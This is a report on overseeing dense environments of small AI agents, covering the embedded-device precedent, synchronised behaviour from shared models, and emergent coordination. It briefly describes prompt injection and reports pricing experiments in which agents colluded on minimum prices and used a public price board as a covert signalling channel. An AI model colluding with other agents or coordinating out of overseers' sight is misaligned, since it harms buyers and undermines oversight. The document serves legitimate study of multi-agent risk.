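# Oversight of Environments Filled with Many Small Interacting AI Agents

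## What these environments are, and why embedded computing is the precedent

Homes, offices, power grids and online services now contain large numbers of AI programs that act without prior approval. Each program is limited, either because it runs on a small model or its owner lets it do only a few things, but the programs share wires and radio channels and increasingly send each other messages. Overseeing them means knowing what they are doing as a whole and being able to slow or stop them. The closest precedent is embedded devices, the computers built into objects such as thermostats, cameras and solar inverters, which filled the same places first.

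In an apartment block of sixty flats, each flat might have one program that runs the heating, another that charges the car, and others that work the door lock, buy the groceries and answer messages. Each program is an agent, meaning software that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Every few minutes, for example, the heating program reads the temperature and the electricity price, decides whether to run the heat pump, and switches it on or off accordingly. An agent is small if it has little capability or narrow authority, such as one run by a small language model on a household device. All the agents in this block are small.

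In a building with 300 agents, 44,850 pairs could in principle affect one another. The agents share an electrical connection, a row of chargers in the garage and the nearest shop's delivery slots. When the cars start charging late in the evening, the load rises and the heating agents hit a power limit. When a purchasing agent orders milk, the courier's agent contacts a messaging agent, which asks the lock agent to open the street door. An environment is dense when so many agents share resources or channels that most of what each agent encounters is caused by other agents. Density in this sense depends on how much the agents affect one another, so a warehouse with a thousand thermometers that only report is not dense, while seven self-managing cars competing for two chargers may be.

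Density matters for oversight because developers usually examine one system at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A heating agent that passes every laboratory test alone has still not been tested with the other 299 agents in its environment.

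### Weak agents and narrow agents

The definition of a small agent covers two different kinds, weak and narrow. A weak agent runs on a model with little capability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small language models as ones that fit on consumer hardware or even on "edge" devices, which include phones, laptops and networked household objects. A narrow agent runs on a strong model, usually in a data centre, but its owner restricts it to a few tasks. The business-software company Salesforce reported that the average agent on its platform could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year. A visitor to the apartment block could not tell whether its lock agent was weak or narrow.

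Findings about weak agents may not hold for narrow ones. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on very small models. Seven agents competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. They ran on old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; large models have hundreds of billions). In each round, an agent's model read the recent counts of how many agents had tried for the resource, written as a string of digits, and gave probabilities for the next digit. A separate program used these to calculate how likely demand was to stay within capacity, adjusted the result for the agent's own tendency to follow or oppose its model, and used a random draw to decide whether the agent would try or hold back.

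Varied populations that learned from reward overloaded the resource more often than a baseline of independent coin flips when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when there was more room. The baseline had an advantage under scarcity because Johnson set its coin to the true ratio of capacity to agents, which the learning agents never saw. Johnson also reports that when a collaborator put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game, these far larger models did worse than the small ones.

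So capability changed the result, in a direction few people would have guessed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests this may be because agents on stronger models re-evaluate their goals and pursue reward, while agents on weaker models keep to the roles the designer gave them. If that is right, an experiment in which weak agents stay in their roles is poor evidence that narrow agents will. An experiment in which weak agents fail is also poor evidence that narrow agents will fail, because a weak agent may fall for a planted instruction that a strong model would recognise as a trick.

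The gap in ability also varies by task. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that small models already suffice for most of what a personal agent does, such as calling other programs, scheduling and summarising. It cites a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks of structured tool use and information seeking. It concedes that small models are substantially worse at open-ended scientific reasoning, writing code from vague specifications and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world. Those benchmarks measure routine tasks, though, and a dense environment also produces situations that nobody planned for. A weak agent that handles ordinary conditions well could still not know what to do when its neighbours all behave unusually at once.

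### From ubiquitous computing to the Internet of Things

The idea of a room full of small computers dates from the late 1980s, when Mark Weiser, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, began to call it ubiquitous computing. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991), the essay that made the idea famous, set a goal of "hundreds of computers per room": inch-sized "tabs", "pads" the size of a sheet of paper, and "boards" about a yard across that served as blackboards or bulletin boards. Light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens already had computers in them, and Weiser expected a network to join these to the rest. None of this needed an advance in artificial intelligence, since a computer could adapt its behaviour in useful ways using only information about which room it was in.

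Embedded computers were meant to go unnoticed, and Weiser compared them to the electric motors in a car. The shop manual of an ordinary car listed twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids. A driver who paid close attention might notice each one start, but would gain nothing by it. The comparison explains well why the technology is pleasant to live with, but it also implies that people have stopped watching the environment around them.

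Weiser foresaw some of the problems, warning that a single rogue tab could record everything that happened in a room, and that cryptography would protect people's data only if designers built it in from the outset. Two of his remarks about convenience also bear on control. He wanted pads to be scrap computers with no individual identity that people could pick up and use anywhere, which makes it hard to establish afterwards which pad did what. He also said that software for such a room would have to cope with devices that come and go, because nobody could ever shut off everything in the room at once.

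Two research programmes carried the idea further. In 1997 Kristofer Pister, Joe Kahn and Bernhard Boser of the University of California, Berkeley proposed "smart dust" to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Smart dust would consist of wireless sensors, each one cubic millimetre in volume, scattered over an area. DARPA funded the project, which produced a working sensor smaller than a grain of rice. At about the same time Eli Zelkha and colleagues at the consultancy Palo Alto Ventures, working for the electronics company Philips, coined the term "ambient intelligence" for surroundings that sense and adjust to the people in them. The European Commission later adopted the idea for its own research funding.

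People instead bought the Internet of Things (IoT), the billions of embedded devices now connected to networks. It was less elegant than any of these visions. Manufacturers sold the devices one at a time, each with its own app, and nobody designed the system as a whole.

### What went wrong with the Internet of Things

*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) is the fullest attempt to treat the IoT as a warning for AI agents. One author works at the French research institute EURECOM and the other at the network-equipment company Ericsson. The paper argues from engineering history and presents no new measurements. Four of its lessons bear on oversight.

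Manufacturers added security afterwards, if at all. They shipped devices with fixed passwords in the code, firmware (the built-in software) that nobody could patch, and little separation between a device's parts. Each shortcut looked harmless in a single camera, but attackers combined many cameras and video recorders into the Mirai botnet.

The IoT also never became one system. Every vendor had its own software and interfaces, and devices from different vendors could not communicate. Morabito and Tatipamula call this a business model rather than an accident and treat it only as a drawback. It probably both hinders and helps oversight. An overseer who wants to monitor a whole building has to extract data from a dozen closed platforms, but a fault that spreads through one vendor's protocol tends not to reach other vendors' devices.

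Owners also abandoned devices, leaving them running in place after firmware updates failed, certificates expired, or companies changed the servers their products relied on. A few such devices are tolerable, but a worldwide population of them is unmanageable, according to the paper.

The lesson that applies most strongly to AI is about ageing. Developers retrain and replace models within weeks, while vehicles, medical devices and industrial controllers stay in service for years or decades. Operators can upgrade their devices a few at a time, which adds maintenance and recertification costs and leaves many versions running side by side, or they can discard working hardware early. The paper warns of "agentic ossification", in which the interfaces in place when agents spread could become nearly impossible to change, as happened with internet protocols.

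Their picture of the IoT understates the harm that simple devices can do together. They describe devices that mostly sense and report, and they contrast a hijacked thermostat, which is an inconvenience, with a hijacked autonomous vehicle, which is a weapon. But thermostats also act, and many now act in groups. pv magazine's *The virtual power plant era has arrived* (2026) reports that a single company, Renew Home, manages 9.0 gigawatts of flexible power from smart thermostats. If all of those thermostats misbehaved together, the effect would be on the scale of several large power stations. The embedded precedent therefore covers physical harm as well as stolen data, provided we consider the whole population of devices rather than each device alone.

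### How far the precedent carries over

The comparison between AI agents and embedded devices holds well for everything that follows from how people make, sell and neglect such products. Both are sold in similar numbers and at similar prices. A smart speaker that can run a household's lights, locks and thermostats costs about $100, which leaves little money for security staff or long support. Large groups of devices share the same settings, because manufacturers set the same defaults on every unit and most buyers don't change them. Owners also pay little attention to the devices. pv magazine reports that home batteries are moving to automatic enrolment, where a household with solar panels and storage joins a power-sharing scheme unless it opts out. A household that never decided to join is unlikely to monitor what its battery does. None of this depends on the kind of software inside, so there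 is little reason to expect AI agents to be different.

Embedded computing is a poor precedent for what the software does. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026), a survey from Ankara University, compares conventional IoT devices with agents built on language models. A conventional device follows rules or reacts to events, using steps its makers fixed in advance. An agent breaks a goal into steps, picks tools for them, and revises the plan when conditions change. Established IoT protocols carry readings and commands but cannot express a goal or a negotiation, whereas agents can send each other anything that fits into a sentence. An engineer can list every command that a conventional lock accepts, but nobody can list every request that a messaging agent might make of a lock agent, or every reason it might give.

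A deeper difference is that what an agent reads can change how it behaves. An attacker needs a password or a flaw in the code to take over an ordinary thermostat, but may be able to redirect an agent just by planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Behaviour can also change without an attacker in the designs that Sevinç and colleagues describe, which store past experience in memory and use it in later decisions. A conventional device behaves roughly as it did in factory tests until somebody changes its firmware, whereas an agent's behaviour can drift away from its test results in an afternoon, on unchanged software, because of what other agents have told it.

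The record of the IoT is a fairly good guide to how many vulnerable agents there will be and how long they will stay in place. Because it is of little use for predicting what they will do, evidence about their behavior has to come from experiments and incidents involving AI agents themselves.

### What is running in 2026 and what is still a proposal

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare, and often used in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The figures from 2026 are much larger, but they are mostly for customers, devices and gigawatts, and there seems to be no public count of agents.

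In the home, Amazon (2026) said on 28 October that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new version of its assistant, Alexa. Its latest small speaker contains a hub that connects to thousands of compatible products, including lights, locks and thermostats. In July, *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) reported an expansion of the assistant's smart-home control, links to outside services and payment options. This is close to the apartment block described above, except that a single assistant now covers tasks that the example gives to separate agents. The many agents are therefore spread across households more than within each one. The speaker's own AI chip does a modest job, which Amazon describes as detecting conversation and filtering out background noise.

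The best figures come from the energy sector's virtual power plants, in which a company's software directs the batteries, chargers and thermostats of many homes as if they were one generator. The market-research firm Berg Insight estimates that 13.9 million home energy devices in Europe and North America were connected to such software at the end of 2025, and forecasts 32 million by 2030. In Gupte's S&P Global podcast *Moving beyond the grid bottleneck with smart technology*, an executive of the energy-software company Kraken describes nearly 8 gigawatts across half a million devices, from grid-scale batteries to home car chargers. *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) reports that home batteries across California together delivered more than 580 megawatts to the grid on the evening of 9 September 2026.

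In a virtual power plant, central software makes many of the decisions and devices such as home batteries carry them out, so 13.9 million devices should not be counted as 13.9 million agents. Because decisions are made in only a few places, an operator can watch and halt the system from the centre, which makes it easier to oversee than a crowd of independent agents. But mistakes at the centre are also more dangerous.

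Large populations of agents, each running its own language model on its own device, are still mostly a proposal. Sevinç and colleagues present a reference design, not a working installation. In it, weak agents on devices react within milliseconds, agents on local servers coordinate them over seconds, and strong models in the cloud set policy over minutes or hours. *AgBench* (2026) notes that agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex rely on cloud models, and examines whether personal devices are ready to run agents. It considers powerful desktop computers, which are far more capable than a device such as a door lock, and finds no single arrangement that suits every case, even on these machines. Johnson writes of autonomous AI devices already competing for shared resources, and treats seven small models without a reliable connection as a realistic picture of deployment. The commercial evidence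 does not yet support this. Most systems in use are either narrow agents on strong remote models or simple devices under central direction, so results from isolated weak agents may not apply directly to them.

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives into miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents whose goals clash, and collusion between agents that should compete. They also list risk factors that depend little on these objectives, such as errors that spread through a network and agents that attackers can exploit. With small agents, these factors may well matter more than the objectives do. Two further questions are what an overseer can see in surroundings that designers meant people to stop noticing, and what anyone can stop when no single switch turns off the whole room.

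## How similar agents act in step without communicating

Many agents can act together without exchanging messages, because anything they have in common can line up their behaviour. Synchronisation means many agents doing the same thing at the same time, whether or not they communicate. In the apartment block, sixty heating agents that all start work at six in the morning share a clock. If six o'clock is the factory setting and nobody has changed it, they also share a default. The car-charging agents in the garage share a signal, the electricity price, and all begin charging when it drops. If all the messaging agents run on one language model, they share a way of deciding, so they may send the same reply in every flat when something happens that none of their owners foresaw.

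These causes often combine, and none of them requires a fault. An inspector who examined any one of the sixty heating agents would find it working as intended. Clocks, defaults and signals have long caused trouble in embedded devices. The shared model is a newer cause, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments that appeared in 2026.

### Routers, solar inverters and thermostats

In the early 1990s, internet routers, the machines that pass data between networks, accidentally became synchronized. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan's *Advanced Computer Networks* describe an experiment that sent 1,000 test messages between Berkeley and MIT, one per second. The losses came at regular intervals. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, explained how the updates that routers regularly send each other could cause such a pattern.

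Each router had its own timer and had started at a different moment, so engineers expected the updates to be spread out. But a router restarted its timer only after it had finished its own update and processed any that arrived in the meantime. Two routers whose updates overlapped therefore finished and restarted their timers at about the same time, so their next updates also went out together. Each of them spent longer processing updates than a router on its own, which made a third router's update more likely to overlap with theirs and join the group. None of the messages the routers exchanged concerned timing.

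Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router could turn completely unsynchronised traffic into synchronised traffic, so an operator adding routers one at a time might have seen no problem until the last one. Their remedy was to add to each timer a random component large enough to break up clusters as they formed.

German solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for use on the grid, created a similar danger without interacting. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use. Older German rules required inverters to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible when there were few inverters, but once there were hundreds of thousands, a modest surplus could have switched off enough solar power at once to cause a severe shortage.

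*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German grid technology forum FNN, counted about 315,000 units that needed new settings, with a combined output of about 9 gigawatts. One option was to give different types of inverter different cut-off frequencies, and another was to have each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. VDE, the engineering association behind the forum, called for a "soft" disconnection between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz. It noted that such high frequencies are extremely rare, so the problem would not have shown up in years of normal operation.

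The government ordered the retrofit in 2012, but it took years even though everyone knew which setting had to change. By August 2014, 200,000 installations had new settings (pv magazine, 2014). The work on some 90,000 mid-sized systems had missed its May deadline because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to take part. Officials had meanwhile found a matching problem at 49.5 hertz. In December 2014, the cabinet adopted an amendment requiring the operators of about 21,000 further plants to change their settings too, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* (BMWi). Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for inverters across Europe since 2018.

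Smart thermostats share a default schedule. A Cornell University study of 2,200 New York homes found that most owners kept the factory settings, according to Industrial News' *Smart thermostats*. About 40% of US households have a smart thermostat, and Rives (2022) reports that the strain on the grid from homes heating at the same time would come in the morning, before solar power is available. The Cornell data show how people use their thermostats, but the strain is a projection. One of the researchers told Utility Dive that it was not yet a problem because few homes have heat pumps. The strain will grow as homes switch to electric heating.

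Britain regulates electric car chargers to prevent the same effect. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before they start, unless the owner overrides the delay. If 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each responded to a midnight price cut, the delay would spread the 70 megawatts they add over ten minutes, at about 7 megawatts a minute, instead of adding it all at once. The full load would still be there by ten past twelve, so the rule prevents a sudden jump in demand but does nothing about a long peak.

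### Why a slight correlation is enough

The inverters would have moved almost as one body. Much weaker alignment can still overwhelm a shared resource if the population is large. Suppose that each of n agents places a demand with variance s² (the average squared distance from its mean), and that every pair of agents has correlation r, which is 0 for agents that vary independently and 1 for agents that always move together. The variance of their total demand is

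n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)

The n − 1 in the bracket is the number of partners each agent has, so in a large population even a tiny r gets multiplied by thousands.

Suppose 10,000 agents are each active in a given minute with probability 0.01, so that 100 are active on average. If they are independent, the variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 99, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10. An operator who provides for 130 active agents will then rarely run short. If the correlation r between any two agents is only 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 100 as well.

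Nobody would notice such a correlation by watching a pair of agents. Two independent agents would both be active in about one minute out of 10,000, or roughly once a week. With a correlation of 0.01, they would both be active about every three and a half days.

The standard deviation also doesn't show how bad the worst minute can get, which an overseer needs to know. Agents that are all idle half the time, and each active with probability 0.02 the other half, have a correlation of about 0.01, and their total rarely goes far above 200. Agents that are independent except for one minute a week when they all act at once have about the same correlation, but their total reaches 10,000. The German inverters were closer to the second pattern, with a shared trigger that almost never occurred.

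*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the formula as an effective number of independent decision-makers, n divided by 1 + (n − 1)·r. The 10,000 agents in the example vary like 99 independent ones. Adding more agents barely raises this number, which can never exceed 1/r, here 100.

### What a shared model adds

Agents running on the same language model can make the same choice even when nobody has specified it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents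 to each create something impressive, over half built either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself.

A duplicated branch name does little harm, but the same tendency harmed the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the others. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. Similar behaviour also overloaded a shared job queue. These findings come from Anthropic's brief reports on tests of its own models, which mostly give no counts and include no human groups for comparison. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models.

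*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 language models with human subjects. Players responded to open requests, such as to name a city, and were rewarded for either matching or differing from another player of the same kind. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, against 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 4% for people. The models often wrote down the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure city can still choose the same one.

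Shared information makes matters worse, even when it is accurate. In one of several University of Tokyo tests of this, from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could take six jobs per round and the smaller could take two. All the agents could see how many requests each server had received and accepted in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still left over all went back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. When the experimenters hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

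A forecast can also lock agents into a bad choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 if everyone used it. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes, close to the ideal 60. The experimenters then added a sentence to the broadcast warning that many drivers might see the tip and switch to that road. The average journey rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents avoided the recommended road and took the other. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The pattern appeared in all ten runs and persisted after 100 rounds.

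Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed it and others habitually did the opposite, which may be why their choices balanced out. In rooms with 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. So when many agents act alike, the harm may fall mainly on the owners who delegated to them.

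Synchronisation can also depend on how the agents' shared state is described, a detail few engineers would think to check. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the August study in this series, placed 17 agents at points on a circle. In each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of where the others stood relative to itself, then moved forward, stayed or moved back. Nobody told the agents to line up. The description was either six summary numbers or a histogram showing how the others were spread over 24 segments of the circle.

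With GPT-5.4 mini, the agents came together in all six runs at both step sizes meant to allow it when they were shown summary numbers, and never when they were shown a histogram. With Anthropic's Claude at the larger step size, the result reversed, and the agents came together in all six runs with the histogram but never with the summary. The agents had no task and no memory, so the experiment differs greatly from a building full of heat pumps. But it suggests that a software update that only reformats a sensor reading could change how a whole population behaves, and that a test on one model family may predict the opposite of what another will do.

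Even a serial number can act as a common signal. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and told them that a third of the group should take part in an activity. Each agent's prompt did not ask for a random choice, but it included an identifier, a long string of digits irrelevant to the task. Agents on GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part only if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

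When each agent had a different random identifier, this worked about as well as rolling dice. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Different identifiers gave no protection if they came from UUIDv7, a common format that begins with the time of creation. Identifiers made in the same millisecond all began with the same low digits, so more than 90% of agents took part instead of a third.

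### Whether more capable agents do better

Johnson's experiment with seven small models, which covered 500 rounds and 20 repetitions at each capacity, gives some reason to think that more sophisticated agents sometimes act in step too, though the results need careful reading. Johnson compared five designs of increasing sophistication. Under scarcity, the worst was a set of identical models that learn from reward, because all seven can move as one herd. Letting different models form groups with like-minded agents helped, since they typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, and no herd was then larger than three or four. With room for only one agent, the resource was still overloaded 91.5% of the time. Yet agents in these groups that followed their model's forecast won about 84% of their rounds, so an owner who looked only at such an agent's score would not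 see the overload.

These results do not support Johnson's conclusion that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware. The design that did best under scarcity was the coin-flip baseline, which used no language model. Its success shows the value of well-calibrated randomness but is little evidence about cheap models.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) is the source of the claim that larger models do worse. In 43 runs with three or four agents each, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while coin flips with correctly set odds would have done so in 26 to 31%. The "smaller" models included GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, commercial models much larger than Johnson's seven. The paper acknowledges that the runs also differed in ways other than model size, so the gap between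 larger and smaller models is weak evidence, though the gap between both groups and the coin flips is harder to dismiss.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, a pilot study from November, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) mixed strong and weak models in one population. Eleven agents repeatedly picked one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won a point while the rest lost one. A single agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.11 points a round more than ten on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With two or three strong agents, the advantage disappeared. With six, the strong agents scored 0.33 points a round less than the weak ones because they tended to pick the same side, which made it the crowded one.

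The strong agents' choices had a correlation of about 0.24 with each other, and the weak agents' choices had almost none. When all eleven agents were strong, the correlation was 0.16. For that correlation, the formula gives about 2.6 times the variance of coin flips, and Chong and colleagues measured 2.59. However, each setting had only one to three runs, and a shared rule is enough to produce the reversal. Six weak agents with an equally rigid habit might have lost in the same way, but the pilot did not test this.

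More reasoning before each answer has no consistent effect either. In the road experiment, GPT-5.4 mini no longer stuck to one road when it reasoned first, and journeys under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, with journeys of about 92 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without extended reasoning. The warning lengthened their journeys, as it had for the original model, but only by about three and five minutes respectively.

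Whether the situation rewards agreement probably matters more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that a correct view of the share's value would explain. The more capable two models were, the more alike the remaining parts of their responses were. This similarity did no harm in simulated markets where the traders had accurate information, and the price stayed closer to the share's true value as more language models took part. When every trader received the same false commentary, the pricing error grew to between five and seven times that of a market with no language models. Capable agents are an advantage when everyone should act on one right answer, but they can be a liability when the answer they agree on is wrong or when they should act differently from their neighbours,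 as with chargers, servers and roads.

These experiments are all small. The groups that acted on a shared resource had between three and 50 agents, mostly fewer than 20, and the agents usually chose between two options. Several experiments had only a few runs. The variance formula implies that even a fraction of the correlations seen here would matter greatly among thousands of agents, but nobody has measured whether agents in real populations, with different owners, tasks and histories, would be even that correlated.

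### Random delays and mixed models as remedies

Randomness worked for routers because their timers reliably applied it, but language models are less reliable at following instructions to act randomly. Ezaki and colleagues report that when they told agents with a shared identifier to choose at random and independently of each other, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were still unanimous. Agents did far better when each was given a private random number. In the original task, three models followed these numbers in all 768 answers.

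That success does not carry over to every task. In the server experiments, nine agents had to divide themselves between a server with room for six jobs and one with room for two, so they could complete at most eight jobs. Agents on GPT-6.1 Sol all chose the larger server and completed six. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions on how to use it, raised this to 7.25. It also raised the result for agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from about five to 7.25. When the whole group received the same number, the GPT-6.1 Sol agents did worse than with no number. The numbers made almost no difference to agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, nearly all of which kept choosing the larger server. In the minority game, private numbers reduced the correlation among strong agents in two of three settings but did not restore their advantage, apparently because few choices followed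 the number.

It is therefore safer to let ordinary code draw the number and make the choice. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents a complete rule, to choose the small server for numbers below 0.22 and the large one otherwise, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. GPT-6 Luna did not benefit in the same way, and a rule in code would have removed that uncertainty. The British charger delay works on this principle, since the charger waits regardless of any scheduling software's output.

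The evidence for using a mix of models, a popular suggestion, is inconsistent at best. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but still more often than people. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models, which come from rival companies, made the same choice for 91 to 95% of a specially chosen set of identifiers, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. In the trading scenarios, models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues calculate that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance. Agents from five suppliers in one building may therefore vary less than the building's manager thinks.

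Varying the settings around the models may do more. Kohli simulated a stock market in which millions of people use AI advisers built on a few models. Giving the advisers different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and adding an automatic cut-off together reduced the worst price moves they caused by 63%. Spreading clients over more model providers changed almost nothing, and adding random noise to the advisers' opinions made things worse. Different thresholds helped most when advisers sold in response to volatility, and slower trading helped most when they sold after a fixed loss. Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and the simulated advisers are equations with assumed correlations. Still, the remedies are much like those of the German engineers, who also considered spreading the thresholds and settled on a gradual response.

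Varying what agents are told can also help. In road experiments with 20 agents, journeys took 71 minutes when all the agents saw only the previous day's travel times, and 95 minutes when they all got the tip and the warning. When five got the warning and 15 got the travel times, journeys took 65 minutes, because the two groups had opposite tendencies. An operator would have to know those tendencies in advance, and they change with the model.

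Adding spare capacity does not require such knowledge. In the server experiments, Ezaki and colleagues either reduced the number of waiting jobs from nine to six or gave the agents one more round before the deadline. The agents still crowded onto the larger server, but it could now handle all of them in time, and no job that could have been finished was lost.

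## How communicating agents come to coordinate without being told to

Agents that can leave something behind for others to find may settle on common words, prices or procedures, and even divide up work. This is emergent coordination, meaning joint behaviour that arises from interaction and that no designer or operator specified. Unlike synchronisation, in which agents simply act at the same moment, it depends on agents being able to see what others have done.

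Coordination tends to develop in steps. Suppose the agents that manage car charging in an apartment block can all edit the garage's booking calendar. One agent cannot get a slot before its owner leaves for work, so it books a noon slot it has no use for and titles it "need 2 hours before 7, can swap". Another agent finds the note while looking for free slots and replies in the same format. Later agents see both notes and copy the format. After a week it is a convention, and an agent that words its request differently gets no answer. If one agent then starts to keep a list of swaps and the others send it their requests, the agents have divided the labour.

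Agents can pass messages through anything that some of them can change and others can read, including a calendar, a price list, a file store or the names of folders, even if nobody built it for that purpose. A manager who wants the agents to work separately therefore cannot ensure that they do by leaving out a chat function.

### How a group settles on a name

The step from imitation to convention is the easiest to study in a laboratory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game, usually in groups of 24 that ran on the same language model. Each turn, the program drew two agents at random, and each picked a name from a shuffled list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five plays, its partners' choices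 and its score, but left out the fact that the agent belonged to a group.

At first, partners rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent used it. Groups on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a shared name by the fifteenth round, while groups on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24. Agents earned points for matching their partners, so pairs unsurprisingly learned to match, but nothing in the game rewarded agreement across the whole group.

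The groups also favoured certain letters, even when single agents did not. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 with an empty memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, no different from chance. After a match, agents almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the letters as interchangeable, these figures would be equal. By the third turn, M led by 56% to 44%, and each further match on M added that letter to more agents' memories.

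An inspector who tested one agent with no history would find no bias, because the bias lies in how the agent responds to its past interactions with other agents. The researchers could measure the bias by checking the model's response to every possible history with two letters and two past turns, but they found this impractical with a longer list of names.

The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed before the rest followed. With language models, the share ranged from 2% on Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67% on Llama 2. It took more committed agents to overturn the favoured letter than the other one, and groups on Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

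These figures cannot be used as thresholds for a real building. The Llama 3 agents remembered three plays instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway. Partners also met at random, while a household's agents deal mostly with the same few neighbours. In a real building too, the threshold depends heavily on the model and the convention, so an operator cannot assume that a group will keep its convention when one or two members persistently use another.

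### Prices and code as channels

In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods that they bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so rivals have a reason to undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

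Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each seller charged. Sellers can use prices as messages. A seller that raises its price and keeps it there shows the others that it would accept a truce, and one that instantly matches every cut shows that cutting is pointless.

Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, though Anthropic calls the matching collusion. Sellers with identical costs who compete as hard as they can also end up at one price, so the relevant measure is how far that price stays above cost. Agents on the same model might also arrive at similar prices by reasoning alike, without using the board as a channel. Either way, the channel cannot be cut, because a market cannot work if nobody can see the prices.

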